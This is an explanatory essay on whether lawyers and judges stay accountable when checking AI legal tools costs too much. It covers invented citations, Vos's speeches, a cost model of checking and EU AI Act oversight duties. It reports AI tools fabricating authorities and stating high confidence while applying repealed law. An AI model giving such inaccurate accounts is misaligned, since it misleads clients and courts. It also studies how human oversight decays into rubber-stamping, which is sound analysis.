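# Can humans stay accountable for legal decisions when AI tools cost too much to check?

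## Legal decisions, accountability and what it means to check an AI tool

Lawyers, judges and members of the public use AI tools to research the law, draft documents and answer legal questions, but courts and professional rules still hold a human responsible for the result. Suppose a solicitor asks a tool whether her client, a small company, can end its lease early. Two minutes later she has a well-written advice that cites twenty authorities, the statutes and past judgments that support a legal argument. She will sign the advice and send it to the client, who expected something quick and cheap. Reading every authority, at fifteen minutes each, would take her five hours and would not show whether the tool had missed a relevant one. The question is whether she, or a judge in a similar position, can stay meaningfully accountable when checking the tool's work costs more than anyone is willing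 to pay.

### Advice and decisions

A client may ignore legal advice, pay for a second opinion, or settle a dispute for reasons unrelated to the law. But a judicial decision binds both parties whether or not they accept it, and the state will enforce it against a party who had no say in how the judge prepared it. If a lawyer takes a bad argument to court, the other side has a strong incentive to attack it before a judge acts on it, while a mistake in a judgment stands unless someone can afford to appeal and wins. So a standard of checking that is good enough for advice on a small contract may be far too low for a judgment that evicts a family, even if the same tool drafted both.

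A machine-assisted decision is one that a human makes after receiving an AI tool's research, draft or recommendation. A machine-made decision takes effect without a human having judged the case. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls was head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked whether people should be able to consent to a "machine-made judicial decision" in a speech reported by New Law Journal (*Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026).

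The line between the two is less clear in practice than on paper. If a judge approves a draft without examining it closely enough to be able to disagree, the judge is rubber-stamping it, and the decision is machine-assisted in form only. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, makes this more likely.

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements, including human oversight, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these include systems intended to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law. The Act calls a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, such as a court administration, a "deployer".

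### Answerability and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the solicitor, the forum might be her client, a court or her regulator.

Accountability includes answerability, which means being able to give one's own reasons, and liability, which means having to compensate for harm. Liability is not the only possible consequence. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two English cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court after actual or suspected use of AI, and it listed the powers available to the court. These range from public criticism to referral to a regulator and, in the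 worst cases, referral to the police. One of them, the wasted costs order, is liability in the strict sense because it makes a lawyer pay for costs that her improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused.

A person can remain liable for a decision without being answerable for it. If the solicitor signs the advice without reading it and it is wrong, the client can sue her, and her insurer may have to pay. But if the client asks why the advice rejects a more favourable reading of the lease, the solicitor can only repeat what the tool wrote. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York court system's rules on AI, makes a similar point about court filings. A lawyer who signs a filing takes personal responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced, but her signature does not show that she was right to rely on the tool.

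The High Court compared the lawyer's duty here with her existing responsibility for a trainee's work. The comparison seems right for liability but is weaker for answerability. A supervisor can ask a trainee where he looked, what he was unsure of and why he dropped a line of argument, and the trainee can answer from memory. She can ask a chatbot the same questions, but the reply is more generated text, which she would also have to check.

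English law largely protects judges from lawsuits over their judgments, so they are held accountable mainly through the reasons they give, which the parties can read and an appeal court can test. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for material produced in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents. It does not generally oblige them to describe the research behind a judgment. If a judge adopted a tool's reasoning wholesale, the judgment would still contain reasons, and the parties might never learn that those reasons came from the tool.

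### How a language model writes about law

Most current legal AI tools use a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model writes legal advice by repeating this prediction. Each time, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, given the question and the text so far, and adds one of the more probable ones. It produces case citations the same way. Citations are common in the training text and have a regular form, so a model can put two party names, a year, a court abbreviation and a number in the right order whether or not any court decided such a case. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes the underlying mistake as treating a generator of plausible text as a database of verified authorities.

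A hallucination is a statement or citation that a language model invents and presents as real. Usage varies, so error counts from different sources may not be comparable. The judiciary's guidance applies the word to any incorrect or misleading result. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used a much narrower test to measure how often successive ChatGPT models hallucinate, counting only citations that matched no real case or that carried the name of a different one.

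Legal publishers and software firms have tried to stop AI tools from making things up by adding retrieval. Before the model writes anything, the tool searches a database of legislation and judgments for the passages closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from real documents and can link to them. This reduces outright fabrication when the search finds the right material. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argued that it also changes the kind of error that remains, because a passage can closely resemble the question without being the law that applies.

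His reasons come from how legislation works. A repealed section reads like one in force. An amending statute typically contains only the new wording, so a reader has to piece together the text as it stood on a given date from a chain of amendments. A fragment can also depend on words elsewhere. For example, one item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution refers only to religious entities and temples, including their charitable organisations. It has no legal effect without the article's opening words, which make it part of a prohibition and identify the public bodies bound by it. A search that omits those words returns a genuine source but leaves out the rule. De Martim did not compare products, so his paper is evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

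With or without retrieval, the quality of the writing is a poor guide to the quality of the law. Careful prose in a human lawyer's memo is at least weak evidence of careful research, since both take effort from the same person, but a language model produces polished prose whether or not the research is careful. Readers seem slow to adjust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found in experiments that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate. The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so a trained lawyer reading about her own field may do better.

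A tool's stated confidence is not a safe guide either. In a test on Indian contract law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that Meta's chatbot often applied rules that an amendment had replaced, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) raises the possibility that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. If so, the solicitor could read the whole advice attentively, feel ready to defend it, and then find that they cannot answer the client's first question.

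### Three levels of checking

Checking an AI tool's output means establishing that it is correct by some means other than trusting the tool, so asking the tool whether it is sure does not count. In *Ayinde*, the High Court required lawyers who use AI for research to check it against authoritative sources. The court named the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer can check an output against these sources at three levels of depth.

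The shallowest check is whether the cited authority exists. In *Ayinde*, a barrister's written grounds relied on a High Court decision, *El Gendi v Camden*, that does not exist. Its reference number was genuine but belonged to a decision about a charity's liability for business rates, so anyone who looked up the number without comparing the names could have been misled. Checks of this kind take little legal skill, and a clerk or software can do many of them. But they require access to case law, and Liu and colleagues point out that litigants in the United States without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

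A deeper check establishes whether the authority supports what the advice claims for it. The same grounds in *Ayinde* stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a homelessness decision. The section exists, but under it the authority "may" do so, which is a discretion, and the argument depended on a duty. Liu and colleagues collected subtler examples from American filings. In one, a litigant put in quotation marks a sentence that appears nowhere in the Supreme Court decision he cited. In another, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a ruling on how precisely a claimant must identify defamatory words, but the case contains nothing on the point. To catch errors like these, someone has to read the source and know enough law to see that it does not support the claim.

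**Soundness.** The deepest check establishes that the reasoning holds and that nothing important is missing. The solicitor's twenty authorities might all be genuine and fairly described, but the advice could still be wrong because an appeal court changed the rule last year in a case not among them. Williams cites a New York judge who identified a similar failure as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which ignored binding decisions of the state's appellate court. *Beyond Ayinde*, in Solicitors Journal, describes invented cases as merely the most visible way AI research fails.

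The output lists what to look up when checking existence and support, but not everything needed to check soundness. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear on the page, from errors of omission, which don't. If an advice leaves out a relevant case, nothing in it points to that case, and Williams argues that the only way to find the gap is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save.

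This is a little too strong. A solicitor who has spent ten years on commercial leases may notice in a minute that the leading case is missing. The judiciary's guidance similarly describes AI tools as useful for recalling material a judge would recognise as correct, but poor for finding new information the judge cannot verify. But the specialist can check quickly only because she did the work earlier, on other files, and even she can only confirm that nothing she knows of is missing. For everyone else Williams seems to be right, and the check needs about as much knowledge as the task. This creates an awkward problem for professional rules, because English solicitors must draw a court's attention to the relevant authorities they are aware of, and a solicitor who has left the search to a tool is aware of fewer.

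### Too slow, too costly, impossible

People who doubt that humans can check AI tools have at least three different complaints, which call for different remedies. Vos (2024) did not distinguish between them in *The Digital Trading Revolution*, a speech in which he argued that lawyers and judges may be left with no economic choice but to accept a machine's answer. He spoke of "masses of time and money", of work that "may take days to check", and of work that might "simply be uncheckable".

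A check is too slow if it can't be finished before the deadline. The solicitor's five hours are too long if the client must give notice to the landlord this afternoon. Liu and colleagues document cases in which American lawyers whose filings contained false citations told courts that they lacked time to check. More people or a later deadline can solve the problem. Five colleagues, for example, could read four authorities each and finish in an hour.

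Dividing the reading among five people would not save the client any money. At £200 an hour, the five hours of reading cost £1,000 however many people do it. Relative to the value of the advice, that is trivial in a dispute over £20 million but out of proportion in one over £1,500. Yuvaraj (2025) put this complaint most sharply in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, arguing that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a matching need to verify the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible.

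Whether checking is worth its cost also depends on the penalties for not checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation would cost them more. If so, courts can make checking worthwhile by penalizing those who don't do it. These penalties don't deter everyone, since Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations and found the number still growing.

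The claim that an AI tool's work is impossible to check is much stronger than the claim that checking it costs too much, and it is often mistaken. Redoing legal research is expensive, but lawyers did all of it by hand before these tools existed. Forecasts come closer to being impossible to check. If a tool gives the client a 63 per cent chance of winning, the case will be fought only once, and neither a win nor a loss will show whether the figure was right. Some legal questions also have no agreed answer to compare with the tool's. A reviewer can test whether the tool's reasoning is defensible, but that doesn't establish that it is correct.

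Checking an AI tool's output can be burdensome for one person and impossible for another. According to the judiciary's guidance, litigants in person, who conduct court cases without a lawyer, rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's account of the law and may not know that chatbots are prone to error. The guidance nonetheless makes them responsible for what they put to the court.

Under the New York duties that Williams examined, a lawyer who finds full checking too expensive can decline the task, do it without the tool, give the tool only the parts she can check, or redo everything at full cost. She can also check what she can, accept the risk on the rest, and sign, which leaves her liable for all of the advice but answerable only for the part she checked.

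## The argument that checking will cost too much

Sir Geoffrey Vos argued that economic pressure will leave lawyers no alternative to signing advice they have not fully checked. He made the argument in six short paragraphs of a speech on 16 October 2024 at Legal Geek, a legal technology conference in London.

The week before, at a European Law Institute conference in Dublin, Vos had heard that the EU's AI Act lets AI assist human decisions as long as humans remain accountable for all of them. He thought advances in AI would test this approach.

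### The premises

As a series of numbered steps, his argument is:

1. AI tools much more powerful than those of 2024 will soon answer at least some legal questions as well as humans do, far faster and far more cheaply.
2. People and businesses will use these tools to get legal advice, and will want courts to use them to deliver justice faster.
3. Lawyers and judges who refuse to use the tools will fall behind.
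4. Lawyers and judges will not be able to check the tools' answers without spending a great deal of time and money, and some answers may be impossible to check.
5. So the humans whom the law holds accountable may have "no economic choice" but to accept what the tools produce.

Vos was forecasting what the tools will be able to do, who will use them and what will happen to lawyers who refuse. His claim about checking is also partly a forecast, since the tools he was talking about did not yet exist. He gave no figures for these claims, and he hedged. He "suspected" that lawyers and judges would be unable to check the work, and said that they "may" be left without a choice. The Law Gazette reported the same day that he thought attempts to guarantee human oversight of AI were doomed, which is stronger than anything he said.

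The conclusion depends mainly on the step from "checking is expensive" to "nobody has a choice", which the speech didn't support well enough. Many expensive checks survive in competitive markets. Companies, for example, pay auditors to examine accounts that their own staff prepared, partly because the law makes their competitors do the same. An expensive check disappears only if the people who could pay for it would rather not and nobody makes them.

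The argument also depends on the forecast that lawyers and judges who refuse to use AI will fall behind. Otherwise, a lawyer who couldn't afford to check the tools could go back to working by hand. The forecast seems more plausible for lawyers than for judges. A solicitor who charges £2,000 for advice that others sell for £500 will probably lose clients. Courts don't compete on price in this way, although commercial parties can agree to arbitrate instead. The pressure on judges comes from backlogs and budgets, which governments can partly control.

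### How the argument developed

Six weeks later, Vos (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument in his Blackstone lecture at Pembroke College, Oxford, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* He placed decisions on a spectrum from mechanical ones, such as calculating a pension or damages for an injury, to those that depend on human empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents. He thought the problem of checking would arise between these extremes, with legal advice and more complex decisions. An AI tool might write a judgment in minutes that a judge would need days or even weeks to check.

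In the lecture, Vos also gave a reason why nobody would pay. He said clients are unlikely to want their lawyer to spend days checking an AI tool's view "once they have established the reliability of that machine". But someone must first check a good number of the tool's answers to establish that it is reliable. So Vos was predicting that people will stop checking once they have come to trust a tool, which is more plausible than predicting that they will never check. He did not say how many correct answers should be enough, or whether a good record on old questions is a guide to new ones.

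Marc Clément, the presiding judge of the Administrative Tribunal of Lyon, had supported his view at a conference in Lausanne the week before, arguing that officials can easily get around European rules against fully automated decisions. A machine's calculations are presented as advice to an official, who signs off a schedule of many decisions at once. A human has then formally decided every case, although nobody had the time or money to look at each one. Clément was talking about pensions, benefits and immigration, where the state makes very large numbers of decisions.

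The following May, Vos (2025) acknowledged more disagreement in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*. He told a conference at Durham University that many lawyers he spoke to doubted his premise that highly capable AI without significant hallucination would one day be available for legal work. He accepted the premise but admitted that "we are not quite there yet". He also withdrew an earlier claim that people would never accept machines making the most human decisions, because some might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody dispute, for example.

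The Durham speech distinguished legal advice from judicial decisions more firmly than before, because a judicial decision is "the end of the road". The speaker repeated that checking AI advice to judges in every case would be very expensive, if it were possible at all.

He also said at Durham that experiments in some countries had shown that machines can give equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions in a wide range of cases. He was arguing that machines might hold back the development of the law, but the point also applies to checking. If the experiments are right, a judge who finds a draft judgment persuasive has learned very little, because she might have found the opposite draft just as persuasive. To check the result she would have to go back to the evidence and the arguments, which is the work that takes days or weeks.

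Vos returned to Legal Geek in October 2025. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) said that lawyers who had been in denial about AI a year earlier were now "piling into" it. He described a new danger that humans might become unable to check what a machine suggests or decides, so that human thought would no longer shape the law of the future. This is a different worry from cost. A judge who doesn't have time to check today could do so tomorrow with a lighter caseload, but a profession that has stopped doing its own research may lose the skill. The two problems could also make each other worse. If junior lawyers do less research by hand, fewer will become specialists who can check an answer quickly, and checking will become slower and more expensive.

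Vos used stronger language in Edinburgh in April 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he said it was "now inevitable that basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expected courts to use them at first only when the parties agreed, but thought agreement would become automatic as people saw how much quicker and cheaper the machines were. He also said that events had largely disproved the sceptics' prediction that AI would never stop inventing cases. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the number of American court filings with invented citations was still growing. Both could be true if the tools have become more reliable but many more people now use them.

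The evidence he gave in Edinburgh does not fully support the stronger wording. He cited a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommended considering algorithmic systems for compensation claims. He also said that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already make extensive use of AI to inform their decisions. This is evidence that courts want and are adopting these tools, but not that judges who use them have stopped checking, which is the part of the forecast that matters for accountability.

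Vos offered something closer to direct evidence about lawyers. As he approached retirement, he said in *Access to Justice Internationally* that clients were already asking lawyers to confirm advice from Harvey or Legora, two AI products for legal work, for a fraction of what the lawyers could previously have charged. If this is common, clients still want a human to confirm the advice but won't pay for much checking. Vos did not say how common it was or how large the fraction was, and a low fee would be reasonable if confirming the advice took little time.

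### What a check is worth to the firm that pays for it

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows when a firm would pay for a check. Suppose a piece of legal advice costs £2,000 from a human and £5 from an AI tool, and a full check of the tool's advice costs £1,200. The tool makes a serious error in 5 per cent of its answers, and the check catches 80 per cent of those errors. An error that gets through costs the firm £10,000 in compensation, lost business and time.

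If the firm doesn't check, its expected loss from errors is 5 per cent of £10,000, or £500 for each piece of advice. If it does check, only a fifth of the errors get through and the expected loss falls to £100. The check costs £1,200 and avoids £400 of expected loss, so a firm that considered only its own money would skip it.

More generally, a check pays for itself only if

p × c × L > K

where p is the chance of an error, c is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the firm's loss from an error that gets through, and K is the price of the check. With these figures, the firm breaks even when an error costs it £30,000. Below that amount checking loses money, and above it checking pays.

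This helps explain why Vos expected checking to decline as AI improves. A better tool makes fewer errors, but it doesn't make the check cheaper, since the reviewer has to read the same authorities whether or not anything is wrong. If the error rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, an error would have to cost the firm £150,000 before a £1,200 check was worth buying. At 20 per cent, it would have to cost only £7,500.

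How checked AI work compares with human work also matters. In the table, a human is assumed to make serious errors as often as the tool does, in line with Vos's forecast that AI will answer some questions as well as humans.

| How the firm produces the advice | Cost of the work | Cost of the check | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no separate check | £2,000 | none | £500 | £2,500 |
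| AI tool, no check | £5 | none | £500 | £505 |
| AI tool, full check | £5 | £1,200 | £100 | £1,305 |

Even with a full check, the AI tool is much cheaper than the human, and it would still be cheaper if the human never made a mistake. So on these figures, the technology does not force a firm to give up checking. A firm could check everything, charge less than it did before and deliver better advice.

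Firms that check face pressure from competitors that don't. A firm that checks must charge at least £1,305 to avoid an expected loss, while a rival that doesn't check can charge £900 and expect to make £395. The client gets a polished document either way and usually can't tell which firm did more work, so the cheaper firm is likely to win the business.

Losses that fall on other people make this worse. Suppose an error does £50,000 of damage, and the firm bears £10,000 of it while the client or someone else bears the rest. The check would then prevent £2,000 of expected damage for £1,200, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the firm still saves only £400 by checking, so it won't check. On these figures, checking would pay for the firm only if it bore at least 60 per cent of the damage.

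If this is right, "no economic choice" describes a single firm better than a whole profession. A firm that checks while its rivals don't will lose clients. If courts and regulators could make every firm check, no firm would lose clients by doing so, and clients would still pay less than they did before AI. The obstacle would be enforcement rather than economic necessity. Enforcement would be hard, because a regulator can't easily tell from a document whether anyone checked it.

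The calculation favours checking in one respect, because it assumes that a check costs only 60 per cent as much as the human work. A full check might cost £2,000 if the reviewer has to repeat the research to find what the tool left out. The tool would then save almost nothing on work that the firm checked properly, and firms would face a much starker choice between using the tool unchecked and not using it.

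A firm can also pay for a partial check, which the calculation ignores. Suppose that for £100 a clerk can confirm that every cited case exists, and that this catches 30 per cent of the serious errors. That avoids £150 of expected loss, so it is worth doing. The rest of a full check costs £1,100 and catches a further 50 per cent of the errors, but it avoids only £250 of expected loss, so it isn't. A firm that counted only its own losses would therefore confirm that the cases exist and stop there. This seems more realistic than predicting that lawyers will stop checking altogether. It suggests that invented cases could become rare in lawyers' work while misread or missing ones remained common.

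Another objection is that the forecast may be less alarming than it sounds. If AI answers some questions as well as humans do, a client who relies on an unchecked AI answer to one of them is no worse off, on average, than one who relied on an unchecked human answer. Solicitors don't redo all the research that experienced colleagues give them. The objection is largely right about the number of errors, but it doesn't help with answerability. If a lawyer signs a tool's advice without checking it, there may be nobody who can give their own reasons for it, however good the advice is.

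### A judge with 1,000 decisions

Speaking in Sydney on 18 August 2026, Vos (2026) applied the argument to judges in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. If a judge is presented with 1,000 decisions, he said, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". His example closely resembles the schedule Clément described in 2024, with a judge in place of the official.

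Vos did not say how long the judge would need. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 decisions would take about 167 hours, or just over four weeks of full-time work. Ten minutes might be enough to read a short recommendation and see whether it makes sense, but not to read the evidence in most disputes. At two hours each, the decisions would take 2,000 hours, which is about a working year. If the court gave the judge one 40-hour week, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

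Suppose the machine is still wrong in 5 per cent of these cases. Then about 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the judge doesn't know which. She can find most of them only by examining all 1,000 properly. If she spends ten minutes on each, she will catch those that look odd on the page, but the rest will read much like the correct ones.

Judges also have weaker incentives to check than law firms do. English law largely shields them from lawsuits, so L in the formula above is close to zero for them, and the parties bear the whole loss. Judges have other reasons to check, including their oath, their reputation and the possibility of an appeal, though the loser in a small case often can't afford to appeal.

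Even so, "inevitably" seems too strong. If a judge working without AI would need four hours to decide each of these cases, all 1,000 would take 4,000 hours, and two hours of checking for each would still halve the work. She would end up rubber-stamping only if the court, or the government that funds it, insisted on saving nearly all of those 4,000 hours. That may well happen where there are long backlogs, but whoever sets the judge's workload would have chosen it.

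The example also fits similar cases over small sums, which are decided in large batches, much better than it fits ordinary civil disputes. Judges hear those disputes one at a time, and the parties are there to complain if the judge hasn't read the papers. Vos thought common law judges were unlikely to use AI for advice on outcomes for some time, and that people would probably accept it first in small disputes.

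### The rule and the forecast

In the same Sydney lecture, Vos set out what he called the first rule of using AI in the legal process, that nobody may use its work product unless a human has checked it. He had already listed this in October 2025 as one of three core rules for lawyers and judges. The other two were to understand what a language model does and to keep private data out of public models. Yet he also predicted that some judges would eventually use AI's work without checking it.

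These two positions are compatible. Someone can support a speed limit and expect drivers to break it. But the forecast makes it harder to rely on the rule, which Vos did heavily. He called the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed" because a lawyer who puts false material before a court deserves the blame, whether it came from a pupil or a language model. This is a good answer as long as lawyers can afford to check. If economic pressure leaves them unable to, the safeguard that was supposed to make AI acceptable is gone, and it seems odd to blame a lawyer for doing what Vos said she had no choice but to do.

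Part of the conflict disappears if the rule and the forecast are about different times. The rule applies to the tools that lawyers and judges have now, which they mostly use for research, summaries and drafts. The forecast is about more capable tools that recommend outcomes, perhaps in large numbers. On this reading, Vos was warning that a workable rule would stop working. That would explain why he kept asking for a debate about where to draw the lines before economic pressure settles the matter. In 2024 he thought requiring people's consent to automated decisions would be pointless, since companies would collect it as routinely as they do for cookies. But by 2026 he had made informed consent his main safeguard against machine-made judgments.

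The rule and the forecast may also concern different kinds of checking. In Sydney he illustrated the rule with the judiciary's guidance, which requires judges to check the accuracy of any information an AI tool gives them. A judge can do that by looking up the cases and comparing a summary with the original. Checking whether the recommended outcome is right is much harder. So judges might follow the rule in its narrow sense and still approve recommendations they haven't properly examined. I find this the most worrying reading, because everyone would seem to be complying.

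Vos has now left office. He announced in January that he would retire on 31 October 2026 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*, 2026). His successor as Master of the Rolls is Sir Colin Birss, who was already the lead judge for AI (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*). Birss has that title in the notice of a lecture he was to give on 20 November (Scottish Legal News, *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*).

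Birss has kept the rule. Under a position statement he issued in October, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, took a similar position on lawyers two days before Vos retired. It said that using AI does not transfer a lawyer's responsibility for a document to the technology provider, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) explained that the council recommended no new rules for written advocacy and that judges' own use of AI was outside its remit.

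The situation that Vos described has not yet arisen under the position statement, and no judge in the judiciary's pilots seems to have received 1,000 recommended outcomes. According to Rose, the pilots have covered tasks such as transcription, redaction, summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and have tested how much human checking the tools need. For most of these tasks, a judge or clerk can compare the output with the original in a limited amount of time.

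Birss has also suggested a strict limit on the number of pages in which litigants in person may set out their case, because judges are struggling to cope with claims drafted with AI (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). Such a limit would give judges more time for each page, though it wouldn't make any single page easier to check. Courts could similarly cap the number of machine recommendations that a judge may approve in a day. If each takes two hours to check, the cap would be about four.

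## What EU law requires of the human who decides

The AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply certain AI tools and on the courts and other bodies that use them, but almost none on the judge personally. It does not contain the simple rule that Vos heard about in Dublin, that AI may assist decisions as long as humans remain accountable for all of them. EU data protection law comes closer to that rule, because it can treat a decision as automated even if a human signed it. Neither law binds English courts, but both show how hard it is to turn "a human must decide" into a duty that somebody can breach.

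### Which court tools are high-risk

An AI tool is high-risk if its provider, the company or body that puts it on the market, intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 8(a) covers tools meant to help judges and other judicial authorities research the facts and the law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court. Tools for the officials Clément described, who sign off schedules of benefit or immigration decisions, come under other entries in the list.

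The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read point 8(a) broadly. A tool falls under it if it helps with either research or applying the law, even if it doesn't recommend a result. High-risk tools are legal, but they have to meet extra requirements. A provider can't avoid those requirements by requiring a judge to approve everything, because the classification depends on what the tool is for.

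One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Vos's 1,000 decisions. In it, a tool sorts similar claims by their facts, looks for patterns of reasoning in earlier judgments and suggests text for the new ones. The Commission treats the whole tool as high-risk, although the sorting might be exempt on its own. It also treats a tool that drafts judgments in small claims as high-risk.

Point 8(a) doesn't cover tools that only transcribe hearings, search by keyword or assign cases according to judges' workload. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a list of examples, treats a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence the same way, on the ground that it organises the material without evaluating it. This seems generous, since a chronology that leaves out a letter can change how a judge sees a dispute.

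Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk. The provider must show that the tool is intended for one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

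The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. Giving a judge general references to legislation may count as preparation, but recommending a result in a particular case does not. A tool never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour.

A tool is more likely to qualify for the exemption if the judge does her own work first. It can be exempt if it compares her finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions she has missed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. A tool that writes the draft for her to check is high-risk. A judge who writes first can give her own reasons, but she saves much less time.

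Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, and nobody has to approve the assessment in advance. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 6*, they must register the tool, document their assessment before supplying the tool, and show the documentation to national authorities on request. The Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, removed the provider's summary of its grounds from the registration form, so outsiders can see which condition a provider relied on but not why the provider thought it applied.

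The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026. It released the draft in May, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a privacy software company. Even the final version will not settle disputes about the law because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

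### The weight of "human-driven"

The Act's clearest statement about judges is in recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" (quoted in Corbo, 2026, *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*). Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain why legislators adopted it, while the articles contain the rules.

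Recital 61 says "must" but is not binding, as Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) notes in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. A recital can still help a court choose between two possible readings of an article. So a litigant couldn't have a judgment set aside merely because it was not human-driven, but she could use the recital to argue for a strict reading of the articles on oversight.

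Even as a guide to interpretation, the phrase is vague. A judge who works out the answer and uses AI to improve the prose has clearly driven the decision. But if she reads a machine's draft, finds it persuasive and signs it, she might also claim to have driven the decision, since she could have refused to sign.

### What the provider, the court and the judge must do

Article 14 of the Act is about human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a provider must design a high-risk tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

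- understand what the tool can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 14 requires the provider to make all this possible, but it doesn't require the overseer to do any of it. A provider could comply with most of the list by giving a judge the full case file, links to every source and a prominent button for rejecting the draft, even if the judge never opened the file.

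The duty about automation bias is particularly weak. The provider must enable the judge to remain aware that she might rely too much on the tool, and a training session and an on-screen warning could arguably be enough. Whether awareness changes what people do is an empirical question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias, as a continuing challenge.

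Schwemer and Koivisto made a stronger criticism in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025): the Act presumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities. They worried that oversight would become a formality in which people monitor systems they don't fully understand. This is a good objection to relying on Article 14 alone, although a judge is better placed than most overseers because she knows the law and can read the evidence herself if she has time.

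Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which is normally the court or the administration that runs it. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also take appropriate measures to ensure that the tool is used according to the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the tool helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a tool, and describe how it will organise oversight.

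The word "support" in Article 26 matters most for Vos's argument. If a court gives a judge less than two and a half minutes for each case, she arguably lacks the support she needs to oversee the tool, however well trained she is. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A court with a long backlog could claim that this freedom includes setting a judge's caseload. The Act therefore leaves open how much time a court must give judges to check the tool.

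The provider's instructions might supply the missing standard. If they require judges to read the whole file before approving a draft, a court that makes this impossible would probably breach Article 26. Providers have mixed incentives, because strict instructions shift blame for errors to the court, but a tool that needs two hours of checking per case is harder to sell than one that needs ten minutes.

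Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of a high-risk tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the tool's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

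This is the closest the Act comes to answerability. Together with the duty to tell people about the tool, it could stop a court from adopting a machine's reasoning without saying so. But the court gives the explanation as an institution, and someone other than the judge could write it afterwards. It could accurately describe why the machine recommended a result without showing that the judge had any reasons of her own.

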